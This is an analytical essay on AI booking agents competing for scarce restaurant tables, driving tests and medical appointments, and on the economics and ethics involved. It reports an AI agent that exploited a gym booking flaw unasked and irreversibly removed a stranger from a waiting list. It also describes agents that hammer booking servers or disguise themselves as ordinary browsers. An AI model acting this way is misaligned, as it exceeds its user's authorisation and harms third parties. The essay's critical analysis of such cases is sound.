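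An investor in New York discovered how far this can go. He asked Instinct, a personal agent that users instruct by text message, for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a Manhattan restaurant that takes bookings through the reservation service Resy. According to ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*, Instinct queried Resy about 200 times an hour, and every 0.4 seconds at the times when new tables came out. That is 150 checks a minute, while a person who refreshes every five seconds makes 12. He didn't get the table. Resy blocked his account, which he found out when he tried to book a dinner with his parents, and later restored it. (Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, dates the block to August, while Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct's AI Agent* dates the request to September.)

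*Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, a New York Times column reprinted in The Indian Express, describes trying to book a table at Sun Moon Studio, a 12-seat restaurant in Oakland, California. Each time the columnist tried to book a slot, someone else had immediately taken it. Muse and OpenAI's dots also failed repeatedly. Eventually dots reached the confirmation screen for a table in late November. One success at one restaurant doesn't show that dots, at $100 a month, is better at this than the free version of Muse. But an agent can be useful even if it usually fails, because its user doesn't have to spend time on the failed attempts.

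Agents can also matter when few people use them. Four rides in a week barely affect Uber's supply of rides, but if a restaurant has ten tables on a Friday, ten diners with fast enough agents can take them all.

### A hundred places for a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people want 100 places that are free to book and worth $40 each to whoever gets them. If everyone has an equal chance, each person has a 10 percent chance of a place, worth $4 on average.

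Now 200 of them get agents that always arrive first. They compete among themselves for the 100 places, so each has a 50 percent chance, worth $20. The other 800 have no chance. The places are still worth $4,000 in total, but the 200 have gained $16 each and the 800 have lost $4 each, so $3,200 of value has moved from the 800 to the 200.

The 800 have a reason to get agents too. Once everyone has one, each person's chance is back at 10 percent, and nobody is better off than at the start. But anyone who gave up her agent would have no chance against 999 people with agents, so each person would pay up to $4 to keep hers. If all 1,000 people paid that much, they would spend $4,000, the whole value of the places.

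| People with agents | Chance with an agent | Chance without | Most a user would pay to keep her agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 5.3% | $37.85 |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | $39.96 |
| 200 | 50% | 0% | $20 |
| 500 | 20% | 0% | $8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0% for anyone who gives hers up | $4 |

Buyers would spend the same $4,000 in total at other prices. If a provider charged $20 for its help with this one booking, about 200 people would find it worth buying, and at $8 about 500 would. Economists call this rent dissipation, which means that people competing for a windfall together spend about as much as it is worth.

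However, $4,000 is the maximum. If competition between providers pushed the price down to 50 cents per booking, all 1,000 people would buy an agent, spending $500 in total and keeping $3,500 of the value. The money also goes to the provider, so only the part it spends on computing is lost. Probably the best argument for agents in this kind of contest is that they can save time people were already wasting. If each of the 1,000 used to spend 20 minutes refreshing the page, agents would save them 333 hours in total without changing their chances.

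This depends on everyone having an equally fast agent. If a premium agent always beats a basic one, people will compete again by upgrading. If 200 of 1,000 people upgrade, each of them has a 50 percent chance of a place and the other 800 have none. In Project Deal, a weaker agent cost its user about $2.50 an item, but when places go to the fastest agent, one that is half a second slower may get its user nothing.

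Making it easier to try for a place also attracts more people. If asking for a table takes one sentence, another 1,000 people who would never have stayed up to check for cancellations might join in, and then everybody's chance falls to 5 percent. The newcomers may include a nurse who works nights and could never compete before, as well as people who are only slightly interested in going.

### Resale bots and personal agents

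People were using software to grab restaurant tables long before Muse, mostly to resell them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reservation scalpers are headed for Philly. Can restaurants clap back?* (2026) reports that tables at famous restaurants such as Carbone cost between $350 and $1,700 on the resale site Appointment Trader. It also reports that one student told the New Yorker he had made $70,000 by booking under false names. When a woman in Philadelphia advertised reservations at the 28-seat restaurant Mawn on Facebook, its owners cancelled all 11 of her bookings.

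A reseller books tables to sell them. The restaurant gets none of the money, and any table he can't sell may stand empty. A personal agent normally books one table for someone who wants to eat there. Resale bots are also easier to spot. The Star's *Restaurant owners are fed up with reservation-hoarding bots* (2023) lists signs that a New York bar looked for, such as jumbled email addresses, disconnected phone numbers and the same 7 p.m. booking every Friday and Saturday for weeks. A personal agent logs in as its user, with her real name and a working phone number. Fingerprint, which sells software for detecting bots, labels Instinct "bad" because it does not identify itself, but adds that most of its users are real customers running errands.

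None of this helps a diner who has no agent and finds every table booked. She could at least buy a reservation from the resellers, for an average of $172 according to Appointment Trader, whereas a table that somebody's agent has booked usually isn't for sale. But the resellers also kept some tables from everyone who wouldn't pay, and more people can use a personal agent with a free tier than can spend $172 on a reservation.

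It is hard to tell whether either kind of software caused a particular sell-out. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026), a San Francisco editor describes trying to book Julius' Castle at noon, when it released its tables. A month of reservations was gone within about 90 seconds, and he found it hard to believe that people had taken them all. But people could have done so without bots. If, for example, 2,000 people were waiting at noon for the month's several hundred tables, the first few hundred to finish typing would have taken them all.

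### Spare bookings and overloaded systems

An agent also makes it easy to book places its user may not need. Someone who hasn't decided where to eat on Friday can have it hold tables at three restaurants. She could always have done this herself, but making three bookings and remembering to cancel two was enough trouble to put most people off.

The harm grows if some people use many agents or accounts. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 people make one attempt each, the other 50 make ten each, and all 1,450 attempts are equally likely to succeed. The chance for someone with one attempt falls from 10 to 6.9 percent. The 50 heavy users get about 34 places between them, but some get two or three, so only about 26 of them get any. The other nine or so places are duplicates, which go to waste unless the users cancel in time for someone else to take them.

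CLH News' *The £95 Restaurant Ripple Effect* reports that a no-show by a party of two costs a British restaurant £55.70 on average, according to restaurant workers surveyed for OpenTable. It is less clear whether agents cause more no-shows. Barmann reports that Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of Golden Steer in New York, told Grub Street that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five when two people are coming. She gave no figures, and a restaurant is more likely to notice an agent's booking if something goes wrong with it, because a correct one looks like any other. In the OpenTable survey, 57 percent of Gen Z diners who had made a reservation in the past year admitted to not turning up at least once, so many people miss bookings even without agents. An agent could even reduce no-shows by cancelling as soon as its user's plans change,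 but only if the user or the provider has told it to.

Agents that repeatedly check for openings put a load on booking systems. If 1,000 agents each checked a page every 0.4 seconds, as Instinct reportedly did at release times, the system would receive 2,500 requests a second. A thousand people refreshing every five seconds would send 200. The booking service has to pay for servers to handle the extra requests, and the page may slow down or fail for people booking by hand. Inc. Russia reports that Resy cites excessive load and security among its reasons for restricting outside agents.

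### Restaurants and the telephone

Meta launched Muse in the UK in the last week of November 2026, and the Guardian reported that some restaurateurs there were going back to the telephone to cope with booking agents. According to Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعيد المطاعم إلى الوراء!*, a detailed retelling of the Guardian article, Resy had banned bots in the United States, and sources at the company said it had blocked multiple accounts that used them to get tables at 4 Charles Prime Rib. Resy lets people book its US restaurants inside ChatGPT, so the ban covers only automated booking that the company hasn't authorised.

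Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself from 11 every morning. He recently took a call from a realistic voice that seemed slightly off, and asked whether it was a bot. It replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process," according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*. Strauss told it never to call again, but found this unsatisfying because it didn't argue back. Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026) says the bot did argue with him, contradicting the other retellings. These accounts don't identify the caller as Muse. Strauss also said he would get rid of online booking if he could.

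Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand and other London restaurants, said that AI was making his restaurants "more analogue" and that people would have a better chance of a good table if they phoned. Kimberley Coke, whom celebrities pay to get them tables through her contacts, warned of chaos and of empty tables in December, but she has an interest in the matter because a good booking agent could replace her. Accounts from two owners and a fixer don't establish a national trend, and Strauss's daily calls may well have begun before there were any agents to avoid.

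A phone line takes one call at a time, so an agent can't use it to check for places 150 times a minute. But agents can still phone, as Strauss discovered, and if a few hundred of them redial at 11, people will get an engaged tone. The phone also makes booking harder for some people than for others, because a caller has to be free at 11 in the morning, speak the language, hear well and not mind talking to strangers.

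### Waiting as a filter

The trouble of getting a place therefore determines who gets one. Yoram Barzel worked out the economics in *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (1974). When someone gives away a valuable thing to whoever queues for it, people arrive earlier and earlier, until the wait costs the last successful person about as much as the thing is worth to her. The longest that anyone will wait is

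hours = value of the place ÷ cost of an hour of waiting

A retired woman who values a table at $40 and an hour of her time at $10 would wait up to four hours for it. A lawyer who values the same table at $60 and his time at $30 an hour would wait up to two. The retired woman gets the table, although the lawyer would outbid her in an auction. A bus driver might value it at $80, but if he is driving when the restaurant releases its tables, he can't wait at all.

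Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that this kind of trouble can be useful. A government may want to give a benefit to people in need but be unable to tell who they are. If it makes applicants queue or go through a tedious procedure, people who need the benefit less may not bother. Nichols and Zeckhauser called such burdens ordeals. An ordeal wastes people's time, but that can be a smaller loss than giving the benefit to the wrong people.

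Much depends on who finds the ordeal hard. In a second version of the example, the places are doctor's appointments, worth $130 to 100 of the people and $30 to the other 900, so the average is still $40. If everyone has an equal chance, the 100 appointments produce an average of $4,000 in total value. If people have to wait instead, and waiting is equally hard for everyone, the wait lengthens until it costs each person just over $30 and the 900 give up. The 100 people who need an appointment most get one, and the total value is $13,000 minus the $3,000 cost of waiting, or about $10,000.

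But people who badly need a doctor are often ill, which may make waiting much harder for them. If an hour of waiting costs them five times as much as it costs everyone else, a wait that costs others $30 costs them $150, more than an appointment is worth even to them. They give up, and the appointments go to people who have used up the whole $30 benefit by waiting.

| How people get appointments | Who gets them | Value after the cost of waiting |
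|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | Anyone | $4,000 |
| Waiting, equally hard for everyone | The 100 who need them most | $10,000 |
| Waiting, five times as hard for those 100 | Others | $0 |

If everyone had an equally good agent that cost almost nothing, everyone would have an equal chance of getting a place. This would produce $6,000 less value than a queue that selects the right people, but $4,000 more than one that selects the wrong people. So we can't tell whether removing the hassle is good without knowing whom it was keeping out.

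The best-known evidence on this is *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), a study of US disability benefits by Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li. The Social Security Administration had closed some of the local offices that helped people apply, and the study compared areas that lost an office with areas that lost theirs later. Applications fell by 10 percent, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 percent. For example, if 1,000 people used to apply and 500 succeeded, 900 now applied and 420 succeeded. The hassle therefore did not mainly put off people who would have failed anyway, though some of the drop in recipients may have come from people who still applied but made a worse case without help. The effect was largest for people with little education and for people with moderately severe conditions. Congestion at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey.

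But hassle can work as Nichols and Zeckhauser hoped. In a randomised trial in Kenya, Pascaline Dupas and colleagues (2016) offered households free chlorine for treating their water, but required some of them to redeem a voucher every month to get it. The vouchers cut the amount of chlorine that households took by 60 percentage points but the share of homes with treated water by only one point, so almost all the households that dropped out would not have used the chlorine.

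The difference is probably in what each hassle demanded. Anyone who wants the chlorine can easily redeem a voucher, but a disability claim involves forms, medical evidence and long waits, which are hard for the people the benefit is meant for. Competing for a scarce place online looks more like the disability claim. It requires free time at a particular hour, a good connection and some knowledge of when places are released, none of which has much to do with how badly a person wants or needs the place. Constantly checking for a restaurant table does show some enthusiasm. Even so, removing the need to check would probably do less harm than removing the Kenyan vouchers, apart from the extra bookings by people who don't much care whether they go.

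### Driving tests in Great Britain

Driving tests show how resellers can profit when a public service has a long queue, a fixed price and bookings that people can pass on. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in December 2025 that the average wait for a practical car test had grown from 5 weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. The official fee is £62 on a weekday, but some learners had paid resellers as much as £500. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, did not expect to bring waits down to its 7-week target before November 2027.

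A learner who pays £500 for a £62 test is paying £438 to skip most of the wait. Margins like that make it worthwhile to run software that watches the booking site all day. This case mostly involves resale bots, and it began before AI agents could use websites. Learners could also pay for apps that watched for cancellations on their behalf. Such an app is much closer to a personal agent than a resale bot is, because it finds an earlier date for one learner who will take the test herself. If she already has a booking, she gives up her old slot when she moves, so the number of tests stays the same and someone else gets the later date.

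Long waits also lead people to book before they are ready. If the wait is five months, a learner has good reason to book a test before her first lesson. She may then have to move the test or waste the slot, and if she takes it too early and fails, she rejoins the queue. An agent that makes booking effortless would encourage early booking.

In November 2025, the government announced new booking rules to begin in spring 2026. Only learners would be able to book and manage their driving tests, which instructors could previously do for them. Learners could change a booking twice instead of six times, and could move it only to a test centre near the original one. The first rule is aimed at resellers, who need to book tests in bulk and transfer them to customers. It does less to stop a personal agent that logs in with a learner's details, because the agent looks like the learner to the booking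 system.

The limit on changes matters more for agents. With six changes, an agent could take a date 22 weeks away, then move it to week 17, then week 12, whenever an earlier one appeared. An agent with only two changes has to choose its moves carefully, and constant checking is less valuable. None of these rules adds tests, so the backlog will last until DVSA has enough examiners, whether or not learners use agents.

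### Medical appointments

There is very little evidence about agents competing for medical appointments. There are few anecdotes like the restaurant stories, let alone a count of the appointments agents have taken or a comparison of patients with and without them. Clinics are harder for agents to deal with than restaurants because many take bookings by phone or through a patient's own account, and staff may ask about symptoms before offering a time.

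The same race exists for GP appointments, however. Many practices in England open their phone lines at eight in the morning and soon run out of appointments for the day. If the woman with the painful knee had an agent that dialled at exactly eight and kept redialling, she could get an appointment that would otherwise have gone to another patient. That patient may need it less than she does, or may be seriously ill. Neither she nor her agent would have that information, and neither would a practice that books in order of calls.

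More is at stake with medical appointments than with restaurant tables, because patients differ much more in how badly they need a place. The effort of calling repeatedly may also be a worse filter for need, since illness makes it harder to keep calling. A patient too tired or confused to spend forty minutes on hold is the kind of person an agent should help, but is also among the least likely to have set one up.

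### Whether agents widen or narrow access

Suppose that before anyone has an agent, 300 of the 1,000 people in the original example can't compete. Some are at work when the places come out, some can't read the language of the website, and some are too ill to keep trying. The other 700 have a 14.3 percent chance each. If everyone gets an equally good agent, all 1,000 have a 10 percent chance. The 700 lose only the advantage they had from free time, being able to read the website, or good health. Most people would probably call this fairer.

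If the 200 people who get fast agents all come from the 700 who already had a chance, the other 300 still have none, and the remaining 500 of the 700 lose theirs. The same technology can therefore widen or narrow access, depending on who has agents and how good those agents are.

In *Agentic Inequality* (2025), Sharp and colleagues divide such differences into availability, quality and quantity. Availability includes being able to use an agent effectively as well as having formal access to one. Muse's free tier removes the price barrier, but a user still needs a phone, online accounts the agent can use, such as one with Resy, and enough confidence to connect them. Sharp and colleagues also note that some people choose not to use agents, for practical or ethical reasons. That choice matters little when a person can book the same hotel room by hand, but in the example where everyone else has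 an agent, she loses her only chance of a place.

Quality matters more in a race than in a bargain, because an agent that comes a close second gets nothing. Quantity covers how many agents a person can run, and arguably how much each can do. The extra usage that Muse's paid plans offer matters when the task is to check a page all night. Jackson suspects that diners will need a premium subscription to do as much checking as the investor's agent did. If so, free and paying users will have the same agent, but the free user's will stop checking sooner.

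But people with money have never had to queue like everyone else. Valinsky (2026), in *The restaurant reservation wars show no signs of slowing down*, reports that 30,000 members pay the booking service Dorsia between $200 and $25,000 a year for access to tables at sought-after restaurants. An agent that is free to use may give everyone else some of what these people already buy, so we should compare agents with the unequal contest that exists rather than with the equal chances at the start of the example. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) takes a similar view of agents in general. It accepts that people with better agents may come to dominate people with worse ones, but leaves open whether this is more troubling than existing inequality. It also argues that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users.

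That last argument works better for shopping than for scarce places. An agent that compares fifty shops frees its user from relying on what one shop shows her. At a restaurant with ten tables, an agent can free her from relying on the booking page, but she still competes with everyone else who wants a table.

Deshpande and Li's results are the best reason to think that help with hassle can reach people who need it, but they concern disability benefits, which have no fixed number of places. An agent can help one more entitled person apply without taking a benefit from anyone else. When an agent finds a learner an early driving test, however, another learner waits longer. The case for wider access is therefore strongest where an agent translates a form, makes a phone call for someone who can't, or finds a place that would have gone unused. It is much weaker where the agent mainly helps its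 user get there first. A diner who can't afford Dorsia can ask Muse for a table at no charge, but she won't get it if someone else is paying for a faster agent.

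## What an agent owes to other users and to outsiders

An agent that books a table a second before anyone else still follows the restaurant's rule. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an agent had moved its user up a gym's waiting list by removing a stranger from the list.

### The gym waiting list

The user, Andrew, is from Melbourne, according to Gupta's *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (2026). He asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's model Claude, to book him into a popular morning class. Within minutes, it reported that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* reports that he asked whether the agent could move him to the top, and that it cancelled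 the first person's place on the list. The agent described this as a test of whether the booking software would allow it. The software did, because it didn't properly check who had permission to make changes.

Andrew moved up to third. He told the agent to put the stranger back, but it couldn't. It apologised and, at his request, wrote an email warning the software company about the flaw. Some reports get the outcome wrong. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* claims the agent took first place for Andrew, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* claims it removed the stranger from the class itself.

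The story depends heavily on Andrew's own account. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that many people are sceptical because he works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told the magazine that nobody had specified which Claude model was involved, and that the latest models from the top companies usually refuse to do such things.

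Andrew had authorised the agent to use the booking system as an ordinary member would. As Sharma points out in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026), he never asked it to remove anyone. He asked whether he could move up, and "only if somebody drops out" would have been a complete answer. Even a direct order wouldn't have made the removal acceptable, because people can delegate only what they are entitled to do themselves, and Andrew had no right to cancel a stranger's place.

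The usual remedy is to have the user approve each action, but this mainly protects the user from the agent. It protects a stranger only if the user cares about strangers. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, published a notice about the case the next day, recommending that a person review and approve what agents do, particularly where they may interact with other users (ASD, 2026). That would probably have worked here, since Andrew tried to reverse the cancellation as soon as he learned of it. But someone who badly wanted the class might have approved the cancellation.

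Andrew gained very little. Moving from fourth place to third meant he needed three people to drop out of the class instead of four, so the cancellation would help him only if exactly three did. The stranger had needed only one. If the list had six people on it and the stranger rejoined at the end, they now needed six, and would lose a spot they would otherwise have had if one to five people dropped out. According to IBTimes UK, nothing suggests that anyone told the stranger why their place had disappeared.

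Booking months ahead can also leave somebody without a place, though it is harder to tell who. If a class has 20 places and an agent takes one before booking opens, the other members compete for 19, and whoever would have got the twentieth sees only that the class is full.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down how their models should treat people the models don't act for. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should only take into account. The second group includes a stranger on a waiting list and the other party in a negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing their interests. It should also be courteous to other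 AI agents, including copies of Claude, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions.

Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. When an action might hurt someone, Claude should consider how likely and how severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, whether the person consented, and whether Claude would cause it directly. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does without instructions. The gym removal does badly on almost all of these counts, because the agent acted unasked, caused the harm directly, had no consent from the stranger and couldn't undo it. The only thing in its favour is that missing a gym class isn't very serious.

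The same document warns Claude against checking in more than necessary on simple tasks, and booking a gym class looks like one. So Claude has to recognise when an errand stops being simple. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude won't always behave as the document describes.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, attend to the circumstances of the people affected, and follow relevant social norms. Those norms presumably include not removing people from a queue. In an earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI already asked models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse.

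One change in OpenAI's Model Spec update could weaken the protection for outsiders. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from "root" level, which nobody can override, to "user" level, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. The user gains by waiving the principle, even though the side effects often fall on outsiders. The practical difference may be small. The update also gives clearer guidance on authorisation, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), and the root level still covers breaking the law, which would probably rule out cancelling a stranger's place. But a user could more easily tell the agent to do something lawful and inconsiderate, such as holding three tables until the last minute. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully reflect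 the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Bluffing in a negotiation

The gym case is easy to judge because hardly anyone would defend what the agent did. Bluffing is harder, because many people think it is a normal part of haggling.

Anthropic wants Claude to basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, though it may keep things to itself. If Claude is the agent for a buyer who would pay up to $100 for a bicycle, it can therefore offer $75 and decline to discuss his limit. It can't claim that $75 is the most he would pay or invent another seller who is asking $70.

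This is stricter than the standard for American lawyers. The American Bar Association's Model Rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to other people, but the official commentary doesn't ordinarily count a claim about what a client would settle for as a statement of fact. So a lawyer may bluff about a client's limit but may not invent another seller.

I don't see how bluffing could fall under the exemption in Anthropic's text for statements that both speakers know are not sincere, such as a persuasive essay that the user has requested. Everyone knows that hagglers exaggerate, but a bluff helps the buyer only if the seller might believe it. If the seller knows that "I can't go above $75" is insincere, the buyer gains nothing by saying it, so any bluff worth making is deceptive.

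Honesty creates a problem for the agent when a seller asks, "Would your user pay $90?" If the agent says no whenever that is true and otherwise declines to answer, the seller can take a refusal to mean yes. The agent therefore has to refuse all such questions, even when answering would help it. The user can avoid part of this problem by limiting the agent's authority. If the user lets it spend up to $75 and tells it to check back before going higher, it can truthfully say that it has no authority to offer more.

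An honest agent also has an advantage when the truth helps its user. If the buyer really has another offer at $70, a seller is more likely to believe an agent that never lies. Anthropic similarly argues that because Claude deals with so many people, a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The agent gains this advantage only if the seller knows which model she is dealing with and that model is consistently honest.

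### Taking the last appointment

Suppose the woman with the painful knee asks for the earliest appointment, and her agent finds a clinic's last opening for today. Ten minutes later, a man with a spreading infection will call the same clinic.

Anthropic's list of considerations includes the severity of a harm and the vulnerability of the people involved. Both would count against booking the slot if the agent knew about him, but it almost never will. Leaving the slot free wouldn't get it to him, because it would go to whoever asked next, quite possibly someone healthier with a less considerate agent. Users would also soon abandon an agent that gave away their appointments.

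OpenAI objects more generally in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it would be ruling on moral questions at a very broad level if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. The clinic's staff are better placed to decide whose need is more urgent, because they can question both patients.

They can do that well only if agents answer honestly. A clinic might have ten appointments and a hundred callers, ten of them urgent, and give priority to anyone who reports an urgent problem. If every agent is honest, all ten urgent patients get in. But if every agent ticks "urgent" to help its user, each caller has a 10 percent chance of getting an appointment, and on average only one urgent patient gets in. A ban on lying may therefore help the man with the infection more than a rule requiring every agent to weigh his needs against its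 user's.

An agent can also be considerate when this doesn't make its user worse off. If she would be just as happy with tomorrow morning, it can leave today's last slot for someone else, and if her knee recovers, it can cancel the appointment straight away.

### When one provider's users want the same table

The person who loses a place may be using an agent from the same provider as the person who gets it. Suppose 2,000 of a provider's users want a table at one restaurant on Friday, and the provider's agents can get all ten tables the restaurant releases at noon. Each user expects her agent to work for her, but the provider runs all 2,000 agents, and its servers have to send some requests before others. The order in which the software sends them determines who gets a table, even if nobody at the company has thought about it.

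The provider could serve whoever asked first, which favours people who plan ahead. It could also draw lots or put subscribers first. If 200 of the 2,000 users pay for a subscription, their chances are roughly as follows.

| How the provider chooses | Chance for a subscriber | Chance for a free user |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Lottery with three tickets for each subscriber | 1.25% | 0.42% |
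| Subscribers first, with a lottery among them | 5% | 0% |

A provider can also favour subscribers without having any rule about who gets tables. Suppose a paying user's agent checks for cancellations every minute and a free user's agent checks every six minutes, but the two are otherwise identical. If a table comes free at a random moment, the paying user's agent will find it first about 92 percent of the time.

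Choosing by need would be fairer in principle, and a provider that can read users' email and calendars might know which diners have an anniversary on Friday. But users would soon learn to mention anniversaries to get a table, and many wouldn't want the company to compare their private lives. The case for considering need is much stronger for medical appointments, but so is the case for letting the clinic judge it.

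Users would struggle to notice an unfair rule, because nearly all of them fail even under a fair one. In the equal lottery, someone who tried for a table on a hundred Fridays would have a 61 percent chance of never getting one. A free user with no chance would have much the same experience. Only someone with records of many users' requests could tell the difference.

### How other professions handle competing clients

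Investment advisers face a similar problem when several clients want the same shares and there aren't enough. If one client wants 6,000 shares, another wants 4,000, and the adviser can buy only 5,000, the adviser would commonly give them 3,000 and 2,000 at the same average price. In a 2019 interpretation of advisers' duties, the US Securities and Exchange Commission allowed other methods, as long as they don't stop the adviser from acting in each client's best interest and the adviser discloses them fully enough for clients to give informed consent.

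A restaurant table can't be divided among users, so the closest equivalent to a proportional share is a lottery. Timing also matters, because an investment adviser who waits to see which trades make money before assigning them to clients can give the winners to favourites, a fraud known as cherry-picking. A provider could do much the same if its agents booked ten tables before deciding who should have them. It could prevent this by fixing the order of users before the tables are released and keeping a record that an auditor can check.

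The standard for lawyers is harder to meet. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer can't represent two clients who are suing each other in the same case, even if both agree. With many other conflicts, the lawyer can go ahead only if she reasonably believes she can serve both clients properly and each gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. One lawyer's conflict also generally extends to the rest of her firm, so giving each client a different lawyer from the same firm usually doesn't remove the conflict. By that standard, giving each diner a separate copy of the agent wouldn't remove it either.

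However, the rules don't normally treat two clients as having a conflict just because their businesses compete. Two diners who want the same table are somewhere between business rivals and opponents in court. A provider with millions of users could hardly get written consent for every popular restaurant, but it could explain at sign-up that it may seek the same table for other users and how it will choose between them.

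Estate agents sometimes act for both the buyer and the seller of a home. Many US states allow this if both consent, but Colorado and Florida don't. In California, an estate agent who represents both sides needs the seller's permission to tell the buyer that the seller would take less than the asking price, and the buyer's permission to tell the seller that the buyer would pay more. Some firms assign a different estate agent to each side.

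The same situation arises when the buyer and the seller of a bicycle both use one provider's agent. The provider may then hold both reservation prices, the buyer's $100 and the seller's $60. It could keep them in separate memories, much as a firm of estate agents assigns a different agent to each side, but it would still choose the model and the instructions for both. That choice can affect the price even if the provider wants to be neutral. At the average splits Liang and Xu measured, the bicycle would sell for $84 if one of OpenAI's models represented both sides and $72 if one of Alibaba's did.

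The provider could instead act as a mediator and set the price halfway between the two limits, at $80. That would save both users the haggling but give them a reason to lie to their own agents. If the buyer claimed his limit was $80, the price would fall to $70. If the seller also claimed she wouldn't take less than $85, the mediator would find no deal, although both would have gained from one.

It is unclear whether any provider of personal agents publishes a rule for choosing among its own users. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as Newsroom America describes it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. This order of authority helps when a developer and a user disagree, but it doesn't rank two users who want the same restaurant table.

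### Coordination among one provider's agents

A provider's agents could avoid a lot of waste by working together. One shared program could check a booking page for a thousand agents and tell them all when a table came free, so the page would get one request instead of a thousand. The provider could also spot a user holding three tables for the same evening and ask her to release two.

Agents could also arrange trades. Suppose Ana has a table at six and wants one at eight, Ben has the table at eight and wants seven, and Carl has the table at seven and wants six. No two of them can make a swap that suits both, but all three get what they want if Ana takes Ben's table, Ben takes Carl's and Carl takes Ana's. In 1974, Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf described a general method for finding such trades, which they credited to David Gale. Everyone points to the owner of the place they like best. Following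 the pointers always leads to a loop, which may be one person pointing at herself. The people in the loop trade and leave, and the others repeat the process with the remaining places. Nobody ends up with a place they like less than their original one, and nobody outside the group loses a table. But the restaurant would have to allow the swaps, and one that is fighting resellers may not want customers to transfer bookings.

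Coordination is more worrying when it affects prices. Suppose three people bid for a flat through agents from the same provider, with limits of $2,000, $1,900 and $1,700 a month, and the landlord would accept $1,600. If the agents compete, the bidding stops at about $1,900, when only one bidder is left. If the provider has two of the agents hold back, the remaining user gets the flat for $1,600 and the landlord loses about $300 a month. The provider would also be choosing who gets the flat. If it picked the person with the $1,700 limit because she was a subscriber, the person who would have paid $2,000 would lose the flat without a real chance to bid.

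An agreement among rival bidders to hold back is generally illegal, but software may reach a similar result without one. In simulations published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Those algorithms acted for sellers and learned by trial and error, so the result is only a rough guide to how language models would act for buyers. Copies of one model may be especially likely to coordinate without an agreement, since they tend to respond alike to the same situation.

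A provider can get most of the benefits of coordination without these risks. Its agents need to share which tables are free and which bookings their users no longer want, but not what each user would pay. Keeping that information private would make it much harder for them to hold down a landlord's rent.

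## Which agents businesses and public services let in

A provider can divide tables among its users only if restaurants let the provider's agents use their booking pages. In the autumn of 2026, some companies turned personal agents away and others signed agreements with the agents' providers. A user's choice of agent therefore affects which shops, airlines and banks it can deal with for her.

### What happens when an agent arrives

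When a user sends her agent to a shop's website to buy a kettle, the shop's software first tries to work out whether the visitor is a person or a program. It may check whether the visitor clicks faster than a person could or connects from a data centre instead of a home. Meta's personal agent, Muse, runs on a virtual machine in the company's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so its visits may look unusual from the start. The software can also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

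If the visitor seems to be a program, the shop tries to identify it. Every browser sends a line of text with its name, called a user-agent string, but any program can claim to be Chrome. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* reports that Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent, identifies itself as Chrome. An agent that gives its real name is easier to block.

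A shop can block an agent, let it use the site as a customer would, or send it to a separate connection for agents, which may require a fee or an agreement with the provider. Some companies combine these options. The fashion group Tapestry lets agents browse its sites but not buy, mainly because it fears fraudulent purchases, according to ynet's *המרד נגד ה-AI*.

Websites block many personal agents by accident, because defences built against fraudsters and programs that copy data in bulk also catch these agents. Walmart's checks have interrupted Meta's Muse even though the two companies are partners, and the property site Zillow admits that its defences sometimes catch agents it means to allow, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

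A shop that can't tell good programs from bad ones may sensibly block them all. Say a purchase by a real customer's agent earns the shop $5 and a fraudulent one costs it $200. If *p* is the share of fraudulent purchases, admitting unidentified programs pays only when

5 × (1 − *p*) > 200 × *p*

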